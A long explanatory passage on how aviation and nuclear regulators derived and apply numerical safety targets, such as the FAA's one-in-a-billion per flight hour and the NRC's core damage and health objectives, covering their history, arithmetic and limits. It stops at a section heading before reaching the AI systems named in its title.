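# Extremely improbable failure: numerical safety targets in aircraft and reactor certification, and why learned AI systems cannot yet be shown to meet them

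## What a numerical failure target says

A numerical failure target is a limit on how often a machine may fail in some dangerous way. Civil aviation and nuclear power have used such limits for at least four decades. In the United States, each failure condition that would kill several people on a large passenger aircraft should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. An accident that badly damages the core of a US power reactor should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

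The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, explains its figure in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that one or more failures or errors cause or help to cause, and that affects the aircraft or the people in or near it, such as the loss of all hydraulic pressure in flight. The condition is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The regulation requires catastrophic conditions to be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects one to occur in the whole operating life of every aircraft of that type. In calculations, engineers express this as a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

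The words and the number agree reasonably well. If an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year (a round figure assumed here and below), a thousand of them flying for 25 years would log 75 million hours. At one in a billion per hour, any one condition would be expected to occur 0.075 times in those hours.

The reactor figure, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), concerns core damage frequency. NRC's glossary entry *Core damage frequency* defines this as the likelihood, given how a reactor is designed and operated, of an accident that could damage its fuel. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, records that in 1983 the Commission adopted one in 10,000 per reactor-year as a design objective for large-scale core melt. The Commission left that figure out of its final policy statement of 1986, which kept two objectives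 about deaths among people living nearby. A staff paper, NRC (1997), later proposed using the figure in decisions about individual plants, as a subsidiary objective beneath the two about deaths.

### Why the two figures cannot be ranked

The aviation and reactor targets are not directly comparable, even when both are converted to yearly rates. At 3,000 flight hours a year, one in a billion per flight hour is three in a million per aircraft per year, or about once in 330,000 years. The reactor figure is once in 10,000 years, so the aviation target appears about 33 times stricter.

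That reading is wrong, mainly because the aviation figure applies to a single failure condition and the reactor figure to a whole plant. The British regulators who first derived the one-in-a-billion figure assumed up to a hundred catastrophic conditions per aircraft. If all hundred were at the limit, the total would be three in 10,000 per aircraft per year, three times the reactor figure.

The events differ too. A catastrophic failure condition kills people by definition, while core damage ruins fuel and may never hurt anyone outside the plant. NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* lists three barriers that hold the radioactive material in: the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel with its cooling pipes, and a reinforced containment building. In 1986 the Commission also proposed, for its staff to examine, a guideline for cases where the barriers fail, under which a large release to the environment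 should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. That limit is stricter than the one for even a single aircraft failure condition.

The 1986 health objectives limit the risk to people near a reactor, while the aviation target limits the risk to each aircraft. Under the health objectives, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of prompt accidental death that an average person within a mile of the site already bears, and no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of cancer death within ten miles. In aviation, if all hundred conditions were as likely as the target allows, a passenger who flies 20 hours a year would bear a risk of about two in a million a year. The aircraft's risk would be 150 times higher because it flies 150 times as many hours.

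| Target | What it covers | Event | As stated | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA, catastrophic condition | one failure condition on one aircraft | two or more deaths | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 in a million |
| The same, times 100 conditions | one aircraft | two or more deaths | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | 300 in a million |
| NRC, core damage | one reactor | damage to the fuel | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 100 in a million |
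| NRC, large release | one reactor | large release to the environment | 1 in a million per reactor-year | 1 in a million |
| NRC, prompt death | average person within a mile | death soon after an accident | 0.1 percent of existing accident risk | depends on that risk |

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the predicted number of occurrences over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours they will fly. Engineers normally calculate it by dividing the probability of an occurrence on a flight of average length by that length. But some conditions matter only in one phase, such as landing, and dividing by the length of a ten-hour flight would make their risk look like a tenth of what it is during that phase. For these conditions, the FAA applies the limit to each flight by dividing by one hour, however long the flight is.

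The aviation target covers equipment and systems, while separate rules cover the basic structure of the aircraft. Neither regulator's target includes sabotage. The FAA excludes intentional acts from the external events that an analysis considers, and the NRC's commissioners left sabotage out of the 1983 goals because they had no basis for measuring the risk.

### Failure rates, exposure and redundancy

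Underneath both targets is the same small piece of arithmetic. A failure rate, usually written λ, is the number of failures to expect per hour of operation among items that are still working. If λ stays constant, the probability that an item fails within a time *t* is

P = 1 − e^(−λt)

and when λt is small this is very nearly λt. The time that matters is the exposure time. It runs from the last moment when anyone knows the item works to the next moment when anyone knows it again.

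Exposure time can matter more than the quality of the part. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a component has a failure rate of four in a million per hour and is checked every 1,000 hours. The probability that it fails between checks is 0.004. If a monitor confirmed that the part worked before every 2.5-hour flight, the probability of failure during one flight would be 0.00001, which is 400 times lower. The difference comes entirely from how long a failure can go unnoticed, which is why engineers worry so much about hidden, or latent, failures.

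The constant failure rate is an assumption. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of university slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a component's failure rate as constant only during its useful life, between an early burn-in phase and a later wear-out phase. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to use the mature rate from that middle period and to calculate replacement times for parts that age.

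No ordinary component comes close to a failure rate of one in a billion. Those in the FAA's example fail between once in 50,000 hours and once in 10 million. Designers make up the difference with redundancy, meaning more than one independent way of doing the same job. If a flight needs only one of its two pumps, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance of losing both is one in a million, because one flight in a thousand loses the first pump and one in a thousand of those also loses the second. A third pump would bring the chance of losing them all to one in a billion.

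The probability of losing both pumps equals the probability of losing the first times the probability of losing the second *given that the first has failed*. Multiplying the two separate probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that the loss of one pump gives no information about the other. Suppose the pumps share a power supply or a mechanic, and the second fails on one of every ten flights on which the first does. Then the chance of losing both is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the simple multiplication gave.

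The FAA's rules count any set of failures that a manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and in general no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however small its calculated probability. A manufacturer can sometimes argue that a failure mode would not happen, but the circular forbids using probabilities to make that argument. So a figure of one in a billion is almost always the product of several failure probabilities, and it is only as reliable as the claim that the failures are independent.

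### Parts that wear out and designs that are wrong

The arithmetic above suits physical parts that degrade or wear out. Nobody can predict when a particular seal or bearing will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of similar parts is fairly steady. Engineers call this random failure, or random hardware failure in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems.

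A systematic failure, by contrast, is tied deterministically to a cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove, according to Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the online vocabulary of the body behind that standard. For example, if a programmer reserved too little space for an altitude reading, the program would work below a certain height and fail every time above it, on every aircraft that carried it. The IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary that quotes an international technical report, gives the probability of failure as 1 once the triggering conditions are present.

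Neither tool from the previous section works here. A replacement unit contains the same mistake, and an identical backup reaches the same altitude at the same instant. If each computer had a one-in-a-thousand chance per flight of encountering the trigger, the multiplication rule would give one in a million for the pair, but the true probability would still be one in a thousand.

One could still speak of a rate, meaning how often aircraft run into the trigger, but finding that rate is a practical problem. Anyone who knew the trigger would correct the design, and anyone who doesn't know it can't look up how often it occurs. A note in IEC 61508, reproduced in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*, likewise states that engineers can predict the rates of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not those of systematic failures, because the events that lead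 to them are so hard to foresee.

The FAA similarly distinguishes failures from errors. An error, such as a mistake in the requirements or a slip by a mechanic, may cause a failure but is not one, and the FAA offers its probability figures only for hazards that are "statistically controllable". Against design errors in complex systems it relies on development assurance, meaning prescribed rigour in how a company specifies, builds and checks the system. There is less agreement on how to treat human mistakes. The report behind the IADC Lexicon treats slips from tiredness or inattention as random failures that may have a predictable rate, whereas the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors.

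### What people mean when they quote the number

Someone who remarks that an aircraft "meets ten to the minus nine" could mean several things, and they are easy to mix up.

The target is a decision about what to accept, not evidence about any particular machine. The FAA calls its values guidelines and says they do not represent accident-rate goals or expectations. The NRC's commissioners instructed their staff to write into the safety goal policy that the goals are goals "and not limits". For a catastrophic condition, the FAA may accept a calculated value up to three times the nominal one as still "on the order of" one in a billion.

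A calculated failure probability comes from a model that combines component failure rates, exposure times and assumptions about independence. The FAA acknowledges that component data are typically not precise enough for accurate estimates, and it asks manufacturers to account for this conservatively. It treats meeting the numerical target as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. If experience shows that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough to show compliance.

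An observed rate is a count of events divided by the hours or years in which they could have happened. It is an imprecise measure for very rare events. Suppose that one catastrophic condition is ten times more frequent than the target allows in the fleet of a thousand airliners, which flies 75 million hours in total. The expected number of occurrences is then 0.75, and there is about a 47 percent chance that the type would retire without the condition ever having occurred.

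Calculated and observed values can also disagree. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) recounts that after the Fukushima accident of 2011, critics complained that the calculated likelihood of a major reactor accident was far below the rate obtained by counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. George Apostolakis, an NRC commissioner, thought the comparison oversimplified and set up a project to answer it. A worldwide count pools reactors of different designs under different regulators, so it is weak evidence about any one American plant. But it does include accidents whose causes the modellers overlooked.

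The last part of a target is confidence, or how sure anyone is that the true rate lies below the bound. It tends to be left out. The 1986 reactor policy adopted mean estimates for comparison with its objectives and called on staff to understand the uncertainties behind them, but the NRC staff acknowledged in 1997 that in practice they had not stated confidence levels when using the goals. A mean can meet a target even when there is a sizable chance that the true rate exceeds it. An analyst might give 95 percent odds that a plant's core damage frequency is one in a million per year, and 5 percent odds that some assumption is badly wrong and the frequency is one in a thousand. The mean is about one in 20,000, which meets the target of one in 10,000, but there is a 5 percent chance that the frequency is ten times the target.

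Before believing such a figure for a pair of hydraulic pumps, someone would have to know how often pumps like these fail and whether the service records come from similar conditions, how long a failure could stay hidden, whether anything could stop both pumps at once, and whether the design contains a mistake. Service records can settle the first question, and a good deal of inspection goes into the others. The same questions apply to a whole reactor, to flight software, and to a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from a written specification of each step. For flight software and learned components, there may be no failure rate to look up.

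## Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

British regulators arrived at one in a billion per flight hour while certifying Concorde, the supersonic airliner Britain and France began developing in the 1960s. Using round numbers at each step, they started from the rate at which airliners were already crashing, estimated the share caused by failed equipment, and divided that share of the rate among the failure conditions that could cause a crash.

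### From the accident rate down to one condition

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA) was a group of European regulators whose work later passed to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its guidance on aircraft systems, AMJ 25.1309, gives the reasoning in full:

1. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours.
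2. About 10 percent of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems, which makes one per ten million flight hours.
3. New designs should do no worse. The probability of a serious accident from all system failures together should therefore be at most one in ten million per flight hour.
4. An aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that would stop it from flying on and landing safely. Each gets an equal share of the total, which is one in a billion.

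The fourth step is there for convenience. The JAA explains that nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the target of one in ten million until someone had analysed all of its systems numerically and combined the results. So the regulators assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that there were a hundred conditions, and gave each a limit that engineers could check separately. The FAA gives the same account in a historical appendix to its 2024 circular, which says that the British regulators had found the full sum "an onerous and somewhat impractical task".

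The JAA and the FAA both start the derivation from one accident per million hours, as does Sassofia (2024), a training company that paraphrases the European text. Some accounts start from four per million, but a tenth of that, shared among a hundred conditions, is four in a billion rather than one.

The regulators took the existing accident record as the benchmark and required new aircraft not to make it worse, without asking how many deaths would be acceptable. An article from the International Federation of Airworthiness gives a separate reason for thinking one fatal accident per million hours reasonable. A person who lives to 100 lives for about 876,000 hours, so that rate is close to the average hourly risk of dying over a long life. The comparison makes flying look a little safer than it should, because most of that lifetime risk falls in old age, and a thirty-year-old passenger normally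 faces a much lower hourly risk.

The answer is also sensitive to the inputs. If systems had caused 20 percent of serious accidents and an aircraft had 50 catastrophic conditions, the same method would give four in a billion. With 5 percent and 200 conditions, it would give one in four billion, which is sixteen times lower. None of these inputs would have looked absurd in the 1960s. The derivation supports a figure somewhere around one in a billion, and the FAA treats it roughly that way when it accepts calculated values up to three times higher.

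Because the FAA's current objectives for catastrophic conditions apply to each condition separately, they don't limit the total risk. An aircraft with 200 catastrophic conditions, all at the limit, would comply with the numerical part of the rule at twice the overall risk that the British regulators had in mind. The total allowed risk also depends on how analysts divide failures into conditions. If they list a loss of hydraulic pressure in the climb and a loss in the descent as two conditions, they get two allowances of one in a billion. A certification engineer could object to that division, but would have to rely on judgment rather than the numerical limit.

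### From the life of a fleet

The FAA defines an "extremely improbable" condition as one not expected to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of a type. This suggests another way to arrive at the number, which is to estimate the total hours a type will fly and choose a limit so low that a given condition will almost certainly never occur in that time.

MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* describes a draft of the FAA circular, known as the Arsenal draft, that summarised the original intent in nearly these terms. The chance that a given system failure would cause a catastrophe in ten million flight hours was to be less than one in a hundred. If the average flight lasts T hours, ten million hours contain 10,000,000/T flights. Calling the probability of the catastrophe on an average flight P, the requirement is

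P × 10,000,000/T < 1/100

and dividing both sides by ten million gives

P/T < 1/1,000,000,000

P/T is the average probability per flight hour, so the limit comes out at one in a billion again.

A fairly small fleet could plausibly fly ten million hours in its lifetime. John Rushby, a computer scientist who works on the certification of aircraft software, gives the example of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, a total of 9.9 million hours.

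Both derivations use ten million hours and a factor of a hundred, but the ten million hours mean different things. In the JAA's version, they are the average time between serious accidents caused by systems, which doesn't depend on how many aircraft are built. In the fleet version, they are the size of the fleet in flight hours. If the fleet is ten times bigger, the JAA's version still gives one in a billion, while the fleet version gives one in ten billion.

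### How the number entered American rules

According to the FAA's history, the first Concorde standard set a limit of one in ten million on all catastrophic conditions together. It also gave numbers to the less severe classes of hazard, but none to an individual catastrophic condition, because the regulators held that no single failure should be able to cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. The figure of one in a billion came later, from dividing the limit among an assumed hundred conditions, and the British then wrote it into their general airworthiness requirements.

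In the United States, the FAA for years judged aircraft systems by a "single fault" criterion. FAA's *System Design Analysis* (1982), the first version of the circular, calls the name a misnomer, since engineers also had to consider hidden faults and faults that set off others. In 1970, as systems became more complex and critical to flight, the FAA rewrote the rule to cover multiple faults and introduced terms such as "extremely improbable". It attached numbers to them only in 1982. "Probable" meant about one in 100,000 per flight hour or more, "improbable" meant less than that, and "extremely improbable" meant about one in a billion or less.

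In the 1982 circular, the FAA described these figures as goals with overlapping ranges, because probability estimates are inexact. It intended the analysis to help its engineers where a design review could not settle the matter. It also allowed shortcuts. In general, it expected the simultaneous failure of two reliable and independent systems, each with its own backup, to be extremely improbable. This first version of the circular classified functions as non-essential, essential or critical. It listed ground proximity warning, which alerts pilots that they are about to hit terrain, among the functions that could be non-essential. Losing the warning does not endanger an aircraft that is on its proper flight path.

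The FAA replaced this circular in 1988 and began to classify failure conditions as minor, major or catastrophic. The major class covered probabilities from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, a ten-thousandfold range, and manufacturers had to agree with the certification office on an acceptable probability for each major condition. The JAA split the range by keeping a fourth class, "hazardous", which the British had used since Concorde.

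The United States adopted that class in a rule issued in August 2024. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) explains that the agency set up a series of working groups with industry from the 1990s onward, and that the last delivered its recommendations in 2010. Europe adopted some of the groups' proposals in 2003 and more in 2005 and 2020. The FAA published its proposal in December 2022. Almost every organisation that commented asked it to stay closer to the European text, because a manufacturer that wants approval in both places has to satisfy both sets of rules, and the FAA largely agreed.

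The FAA said it acted because failures in aircraft systems had caused accidents and incidents, some of them partly because the design standards did too little about latent failures. The old rules also set different safety criteria for different systems, which made less sense once manufacturers began to integrate systems that were once separate. The new rule applies one set of criteria to most systems and limits the combinations in which a latent failure leaves an aircraft one failure away from catastrophe.

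Three days later the FAA issued the current circular. It also carries out Congress's 2020 instruction, given after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to make manufacturers document certain failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them. The figure of one in a billion did not change.

### The five severity classes

The British regulators' idea was that the worse an outcome is, the rarer it has to be. The FAA now sorts failures into five classes by severity, and the allowed probability falls by a factor of a hundred at each step from minor to catastrophic.

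| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Upper limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | inconvenience | any | none |
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | significantly smaller margins, significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | much smaller margins, a crew too strained to be relied on, serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
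| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

The limits are order-of-magnitude figures. The FAA may allow a calculated probability to exceed the limit by a factor of three for catastrophic and hazardous conditions, and by a factor of two for major ones. It may allow a larger factor in individual cases, because at very low probabilities many features of the analysis can change the result. Manufacturers don't have to calculate probabilities for minor conditions, because the FAA regards current airliners as meeting that limit by following common industry practice.

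Each frequency term also has a definition in words, which can be compared with the numbers using the previous section's fleet of a thousand airliners, each flying 75,000 hours in its life. The FAA describes an extremely remote condition as one that may occur a few times in the life of all aircraft of a type. That fits the limit for a hazardous condition, which would be expected 7.5 times in this fleet. The FAA describes a remote condition as one that is not anticipated to happen to each aircraft but may happen several times among a number of them. A major condition at its limit would be expected 750 times in the fleet, and a little over half the aircraft would have it at least once. The wording is just about consistent with that number, but someone who had read only the words would probably picture something much rarer.

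The class also determines how much work the manufacturer has to do. For a major condition, engineering judgment and the service record of similar equipment may be enough. For a catastrophic one, the FAA expects a very thorough assessment, usually with both a qualitative argument and a calculation. Choosing the class also takes judgment, and an error changes the limit by a factor of a hundred. If engineers classify a condition as hazardous because they expect the crew to cope with it, and the crew can't, its limit is one in ten million when it should be one in a billion.

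### The ban on single failures

The numerical limit covers only one of the two requirements for catastrophic conditions. Under EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24*, such a condition must be extremely improbable and must not result from a single failure. The American rule now has the same two requirements. As the previous section noted, the single-failure requirement applies however small the calculated probability is.

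That is justified because service records can't show that a single part fails less than once in a billion hours. Even the best component in the FAA's worked example fails a hundred times more often than that. Service records can support claims about parts that fail on one flight in 100,000, and two such parts are enough if they fail independently. In its 1988 circular, the FAA wrote that experience without a particular failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough".

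The FAA may make an exception to the ban if a single failure would be catastrophic only in operating or environmental conditions that are themselves extremely remote. It may also make one if the physics of the failure is so implausible that the agency agrees it will never happen. For this second exception, the 1988 version required that any knowledgeable and experienced person would "unequivocally conclude" that the failure would not occur.

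This rule excludes some dangerous failures that other rules cover, including jams of the flight controls, certain brake failures, and engines that burst and throw out fragments. It also exempts evacuation equipment, because evacuations differ so much that the FAA could not define scenarios in which a manufacturer might demonstrate compliance. The FAA requires specific design features or reliability tests instead. The hundred conditions of the original derivation were therefore never meant to cover everything that can go wrong with an aircraft.

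EASA is stricter still about flutter, a violent vibration that can destroy a wing or tail. In its guidance for aircraft whose stability depends on the flight control system, EASA does not normally accept the loss of two hydraulic systems as extremely improbable, whatever the calculated probability. The manufacturer has to assume that this loss will happen and show that the aircraft stays stable.

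### What the limit allows in a large fleet

Suppose an aircraft has a hundred catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit, so that the total is one in ten million per flight hour. The expected number of catastrophes is then one for a fleet that flies ten million hours and ten for a fleet that flies 100 million. If every condition used the factor of three that the FAA may allow, the larger fleet's expected number would be thirty.

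| Total hours flown by the type | Expected occurrences of one condition at the limit | Expected catastrophes from 100 such conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.01 | 1 |
| 75 million | 0.075 | 7.5 |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 10 |

On this view, the number is a legacy of small fleets. It suited a type like Concorde, with only twenty aircraft, but it makes "not anticipated to occur" a weak assurance for a type with thousands. The phrase still holds fairly well for any one condition, which has about a 10 percent chance of occurring even over 100 million hours. But it fails for the hundred conditions together, since the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent even in the ten-million-hour fleet.

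The objection is even stronger against the FAA's own stated aim. In the current circular, the FAA writes that it has meant the term to describe conditions so unlikely that nobody expects them on any large aircraft the standard covers, not just on one type. But because it approves one type at a time, it asks each manufacturer only for a "sufficiently conservative" showing about its own aircraft.

How much this matters depends on whom the limit is meant to protect. A passenger on a given flight faces the same risk whether the airline's aircraft is one of a hundred or one of ten thousand, so a fixed rate per hour treats passengers equally. The public hears about crashes across the whole fleet, so it sees more of them as fleets grow. A limit that tightened with fleet size would keep the number of crashes constant, but it would be awkward to apply because nobody knows at certification how many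 aircraft a manufacturer will sell. A successful design could fall out of compliance as more aircraft were built.

The FAA has three answers to the objection, though it doesn't present them as replies. The first, already mentioned, is that its values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. This is a fair answer to the arithmetic above, because the test assumes that every condition is at its limit, and fail-safe design puts many of them well below it. A rough calculation supports this. If 20,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year with a hundred conditions at the limit, system failures alone would destroy about six a year. In most recent years the world's airlines have had only a handful of fatal accidents from all causes.

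But this answer leaves the number without its original justification. The FAA itself says that British regulators derived it by dividing up "statistical rate goals." Without those goals, the best reason for choosing one in a billion over one in 100 million or one in ten billion is that regulators have used it for a long time.

The second answer is the restriction to "statistically controllable" hazards mentioned in the previous section. It makes the problem worse, because the calculation leaves out design mistakes and errors by crews and mechanics. A fleet whose hardware failures added up to exactly the permitted total would still crash more often than that total allows.

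The third answer, that the record is good, is the strongest. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde values because the safety aircraft have achieved in service continues to be acceptable. It credits that safety to fail-safe design combined with qualitative and quantitative guidance, so it is hard to tell how much the number contributes. Regulators have never certified large airliners by the number alone, or by everything except the number, so there is no comparison that would isolate its effect. When the FAA decided in the same week that latent failures needed tighter control, it kept the limit for catastrophic conditions and restricted how failures may combine.

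The accident rate in the first step of the derivation is also out of date. If serious accidents now happened once in ten million hours instead of once in a million, the one in ten million allowed for system failures would equal the entire accident rate instead of the intended tenth. Repeating the 1960s calculation with the lower rate would give a target of one in ten billion per failure condition.

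Regulators have applied the old figure to new kinds of aircraft, although it was based on a guess that large airliners have a hundred failure conditions. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply one in a billion to small electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas.

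## Where the reactor health objectives and core damage goals come from

British aviation regulators could start from crash records. American reactor regulators had very few serious accidents to count, so they started from the risk of death from other causes and asked how much a power plant could be allowed to add to it.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls for "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and Congress left regulators to decide what that meant. For two decades they made pessimistic assumptions about a few hypothetical accidents and required plants to cope with those. According to the NRC's history of the safety goals, nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of these plants until 1975, when the agency published its first full study of reactor risk.

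In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, suggested setting an acceptable frequency for each size of accident, measured by the amount of radioactive iodine released. In 1973 the staff of the NRC's predecessor suggested that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. By "serious" they meant one that would expose someone to more than 25 rem, a radiation dose too small to make most people ill straight away. Three years later the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert panel that advises the NRC, proposed the same frequency for an accident as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet. This was much more lenient, because it allowed a far worse accident to happen just as often.

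### Two goals and two objectives

In 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania, and a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its safety philosophy. The ACRS produced a trial set of goals the next year. For each kind of risk it proposed a numerical limit, above which a plant would be unacceptable, and a lower number to aim for.

The trial set included a goal of no more than one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 reactor-years, and a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release. The committee wanted both because it doubted that anyone could show, with very high confidence, that melts would be much rarer than its goal, given the difficulty of accounting for sabotage, earthquakes and accidents with several failures at once. The melt goal, the best-known number in reactor safety, was therefore already near the limit of what engineers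 could demonstrate when the committee proposed it.

The committee also compared nuclear power with coal, estimating that pollution from a coal plant kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little over a year's output from a large reactor. For the same amount of electricity, it wanted a nuclear plant to cause fewer than two delayed cancer deaths, with ten as the upper limit.

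The Commission's final policy statement of 1986 sets two qualitative goals and two numerical objectives. *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000), written for the commissioners by the head of the NRC's staff, describes them. Under the first goal, individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a plant. Under the second, the risk to society should be no worse than that of generating electricity by other practical means, and should not add significantly to society's other risks. Neither numerical objective includes the comparison with other power sources that the ACRS had tried to make.

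As the first section explained, the two health objectives allow reactors to add up to 0.1 percent to people's existing risks of prompt death and fatal cancer. In practice, analysts use fixed figures of 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for fatal cancer. When the NRC invited comments on a new licensing rule, one commenter complained that the basis for these figures was unclear. NRC (2026) replied that the history of the goals was well documented.

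The calculation is short. In 1980 roughly 105,000 Americans died in accidents and 415,000 died of cancer, out of about 227 million. That is 4.6 in 10,000 and 1.8 in 1,000, which round to 5 in 10,000 and 2 in 1,000. Taking 0.1 percent of each gives

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5/10,000,000

0.001 × 2/1,000 = 2/1,000,000

Because the objectives are percentages of background risk, they should strictly change as that risk changes. In 2022, drug overdoses helped push accidental deaths to about 227,000 in a population of 333 million, or nearly 7 in 10,000. That would make the first objective nearly 7 in 10 million, so people living beside reactors would get slightly weaker protection because more Americans were dying of overdoses.

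The analyst averages the risk of prompt death over everyone living within a mile of the site boundary, or assumes a resident one mile away if nobody lives there. For cancer, the Commission used a 50-mile radius in 1983 and cut it to ten miles in 1986. The smaller radius makes the test harder to pass, because the people closest to the plant get the highest doses and a wider circle averages their risk with that of people who get very little.

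The Commission chose 0.1 percent by judgment. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) reprints the Commission's reasons alongside proposed changes. The Commission thought the ratio low enough that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern, and it added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant. It also argued that the extra cancers would be a small fraction of normal year-to-year variation.

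If 50,000 people live within ten miles of a reactor, about 100 of them die of cancer in a typical year, and chance alone moves the count by around ten in either direction. The objective allows an additional tenth of a death per year, or one per decade. An increase that small is easy to defend as insignificant, but it is also too small to detect in death records, so counting deaths cannot show whether a reactor meets the objective.

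### From deaths to damaged fuel

To test a plant against the health objectives, analysts have to estimate how often accidents would damage the fuel, how often the containment would then fail, how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would take it and how fast people would leave. The final steps of this calculation are the most uncertain. In a 1996 letter attached to the staff paper *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Callan, 1998), the ACRS called it impractical to rely on the health objectives alone for individual plants.

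It preferred to stop the calculation earlier and set limits on two events inside the plant. One was core damage. The other was a large early release, in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes the containment before the people nearby have evacuated. The link between these events and the health objectives is a multiplication:

yearly risk of death = yearly frequency of the event × chance that the event kills a given person nearby

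Dividing a health objective by the frequency of an event gives the highest chance of death, if the event occurs, that still meets the objective. The NRC settled on a frequency of one in 100,000 per reactor-year for large early releases. Dividing the prompt-death objective of 5 in 10 million by that frequency gives one in twenty. So a plant that just meets the release figure also meets the prompt-death objective, provided that a large early release would kill no more than one in twenty people living within a mile.

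| Event and frequency per reactor-year | Highest tolerable chance of prompt death, within a mile | Highest tolerable chance of fatal cancer, within ten miles |
|---|---|---|
| Large release, 1 in a million | 1 in 2 | no ceiling |
| Large early release, 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 |
| Core damage, 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 |
| Core damage, 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |

The first row shows the 1986 guideline on large releases. At the guideline's frequency, a release could kill half the people within a mile and the plant would still meet the prompt-death objective. The staff concluded that the guideline would be stricter than the health objectives however they defined a large release, and in 1993 the Commission let them drop the work. The ACRS later observed that a frequency of one in 100,000, ten times higher, was consistent with the prompt-death objective.

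The ACRS wrote in its 1996 letter that the health objectives by themselves could permit a core damage frequency above one in 1,000 per reactor-year. That would be true only if an average core damage accident had less than a one in 2,000 chance of promptly killing a given neighbour, and less than a one in 500 chance of giving a given person within ten miles a fatal cancer. Those values are plausible if the containment usually holds. But the United States has about a hundred power reactors, so at a frequency of one in 1,000 it could meet the health objectives and still have a core damage accident like Three Mile Island about once a decade.

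The figure of one in 10,000 is at least ten times stricter than the health objectives require, so it can't have come from them. The Commission kept it as a goal for preventing accidents, and in 1990 called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for that part of its regulations. Together, the two subsidiary figures also imply a rough standard for containment, that no more than about one core damage accident in ten may lead to a large early release.

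### The vote on core damage

In the same 1996 letter, the ACRS recommended raising the core damage goal of one in 10,000 from a subsidiary goal to a fundamental one, alongside the health objectives. Shirley Jackson, the NRC's chairman, gave arguments for and against this in a memorandum the next year. In favour, she noted that the figure already served as a fundamental goal in practice, and that a core damage figure derived from the health objectives might be unacceptably large. Against it, she noted that several operating plants did not meet the goal according to their own risk studies. The goal was also harder to justify on social grounds, because the health objectives compare reactors with other causes of death and a limit on core damage does not.

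The staff asked for another year to study the question and then held a public workshop in November 1999, where hardly anyone supported a change. Industry representatives objected that promoting the subsidiary figures would in effect create a new and much more conservative goal. A representative of Public Citizen, a consumer group, feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules, and doubted the risk assessments behind them.

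Travers proposed a compromise. The number would stay subsidiary, but the Commission would make a goal of a sentence already in the policy statement, about providing reasonable assurance that a severe core damage accident will not happen at a US plant. The commissioners rejected this by three votes to two, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000). Nils Diaz thought it would confuse a neat structure, in which the two goals and the two objectives each covered individuals and society. Jeffrey Merrifield thought the existing goals were enough to support the subsidiary figures.

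Richard Meserve, by then the chairman, voted for the sentence but against promoting the number. He wrote that analysts could shift a calculated core damage frequency by subtly changing their assumptions, and that plant owners might be tempted to "tweak" their models to comply. This is a good point, and it also applies to a subsidiary figure, because an owner who wants the NRC to approve a change to a plant has much the same reason to choose favourable assumptions.

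The ACRS had also raised the problem of short periods of high risk, which a yearly average hides. It gave the example of a core damage frequency of one in 100 per reactor-year that lasts for a day. That day would add about 27 percent of a full year's risk at one in 10,000. The NRC's commissioners left this problem to the rules on maintenance and operating conditions.

### Limits and aims

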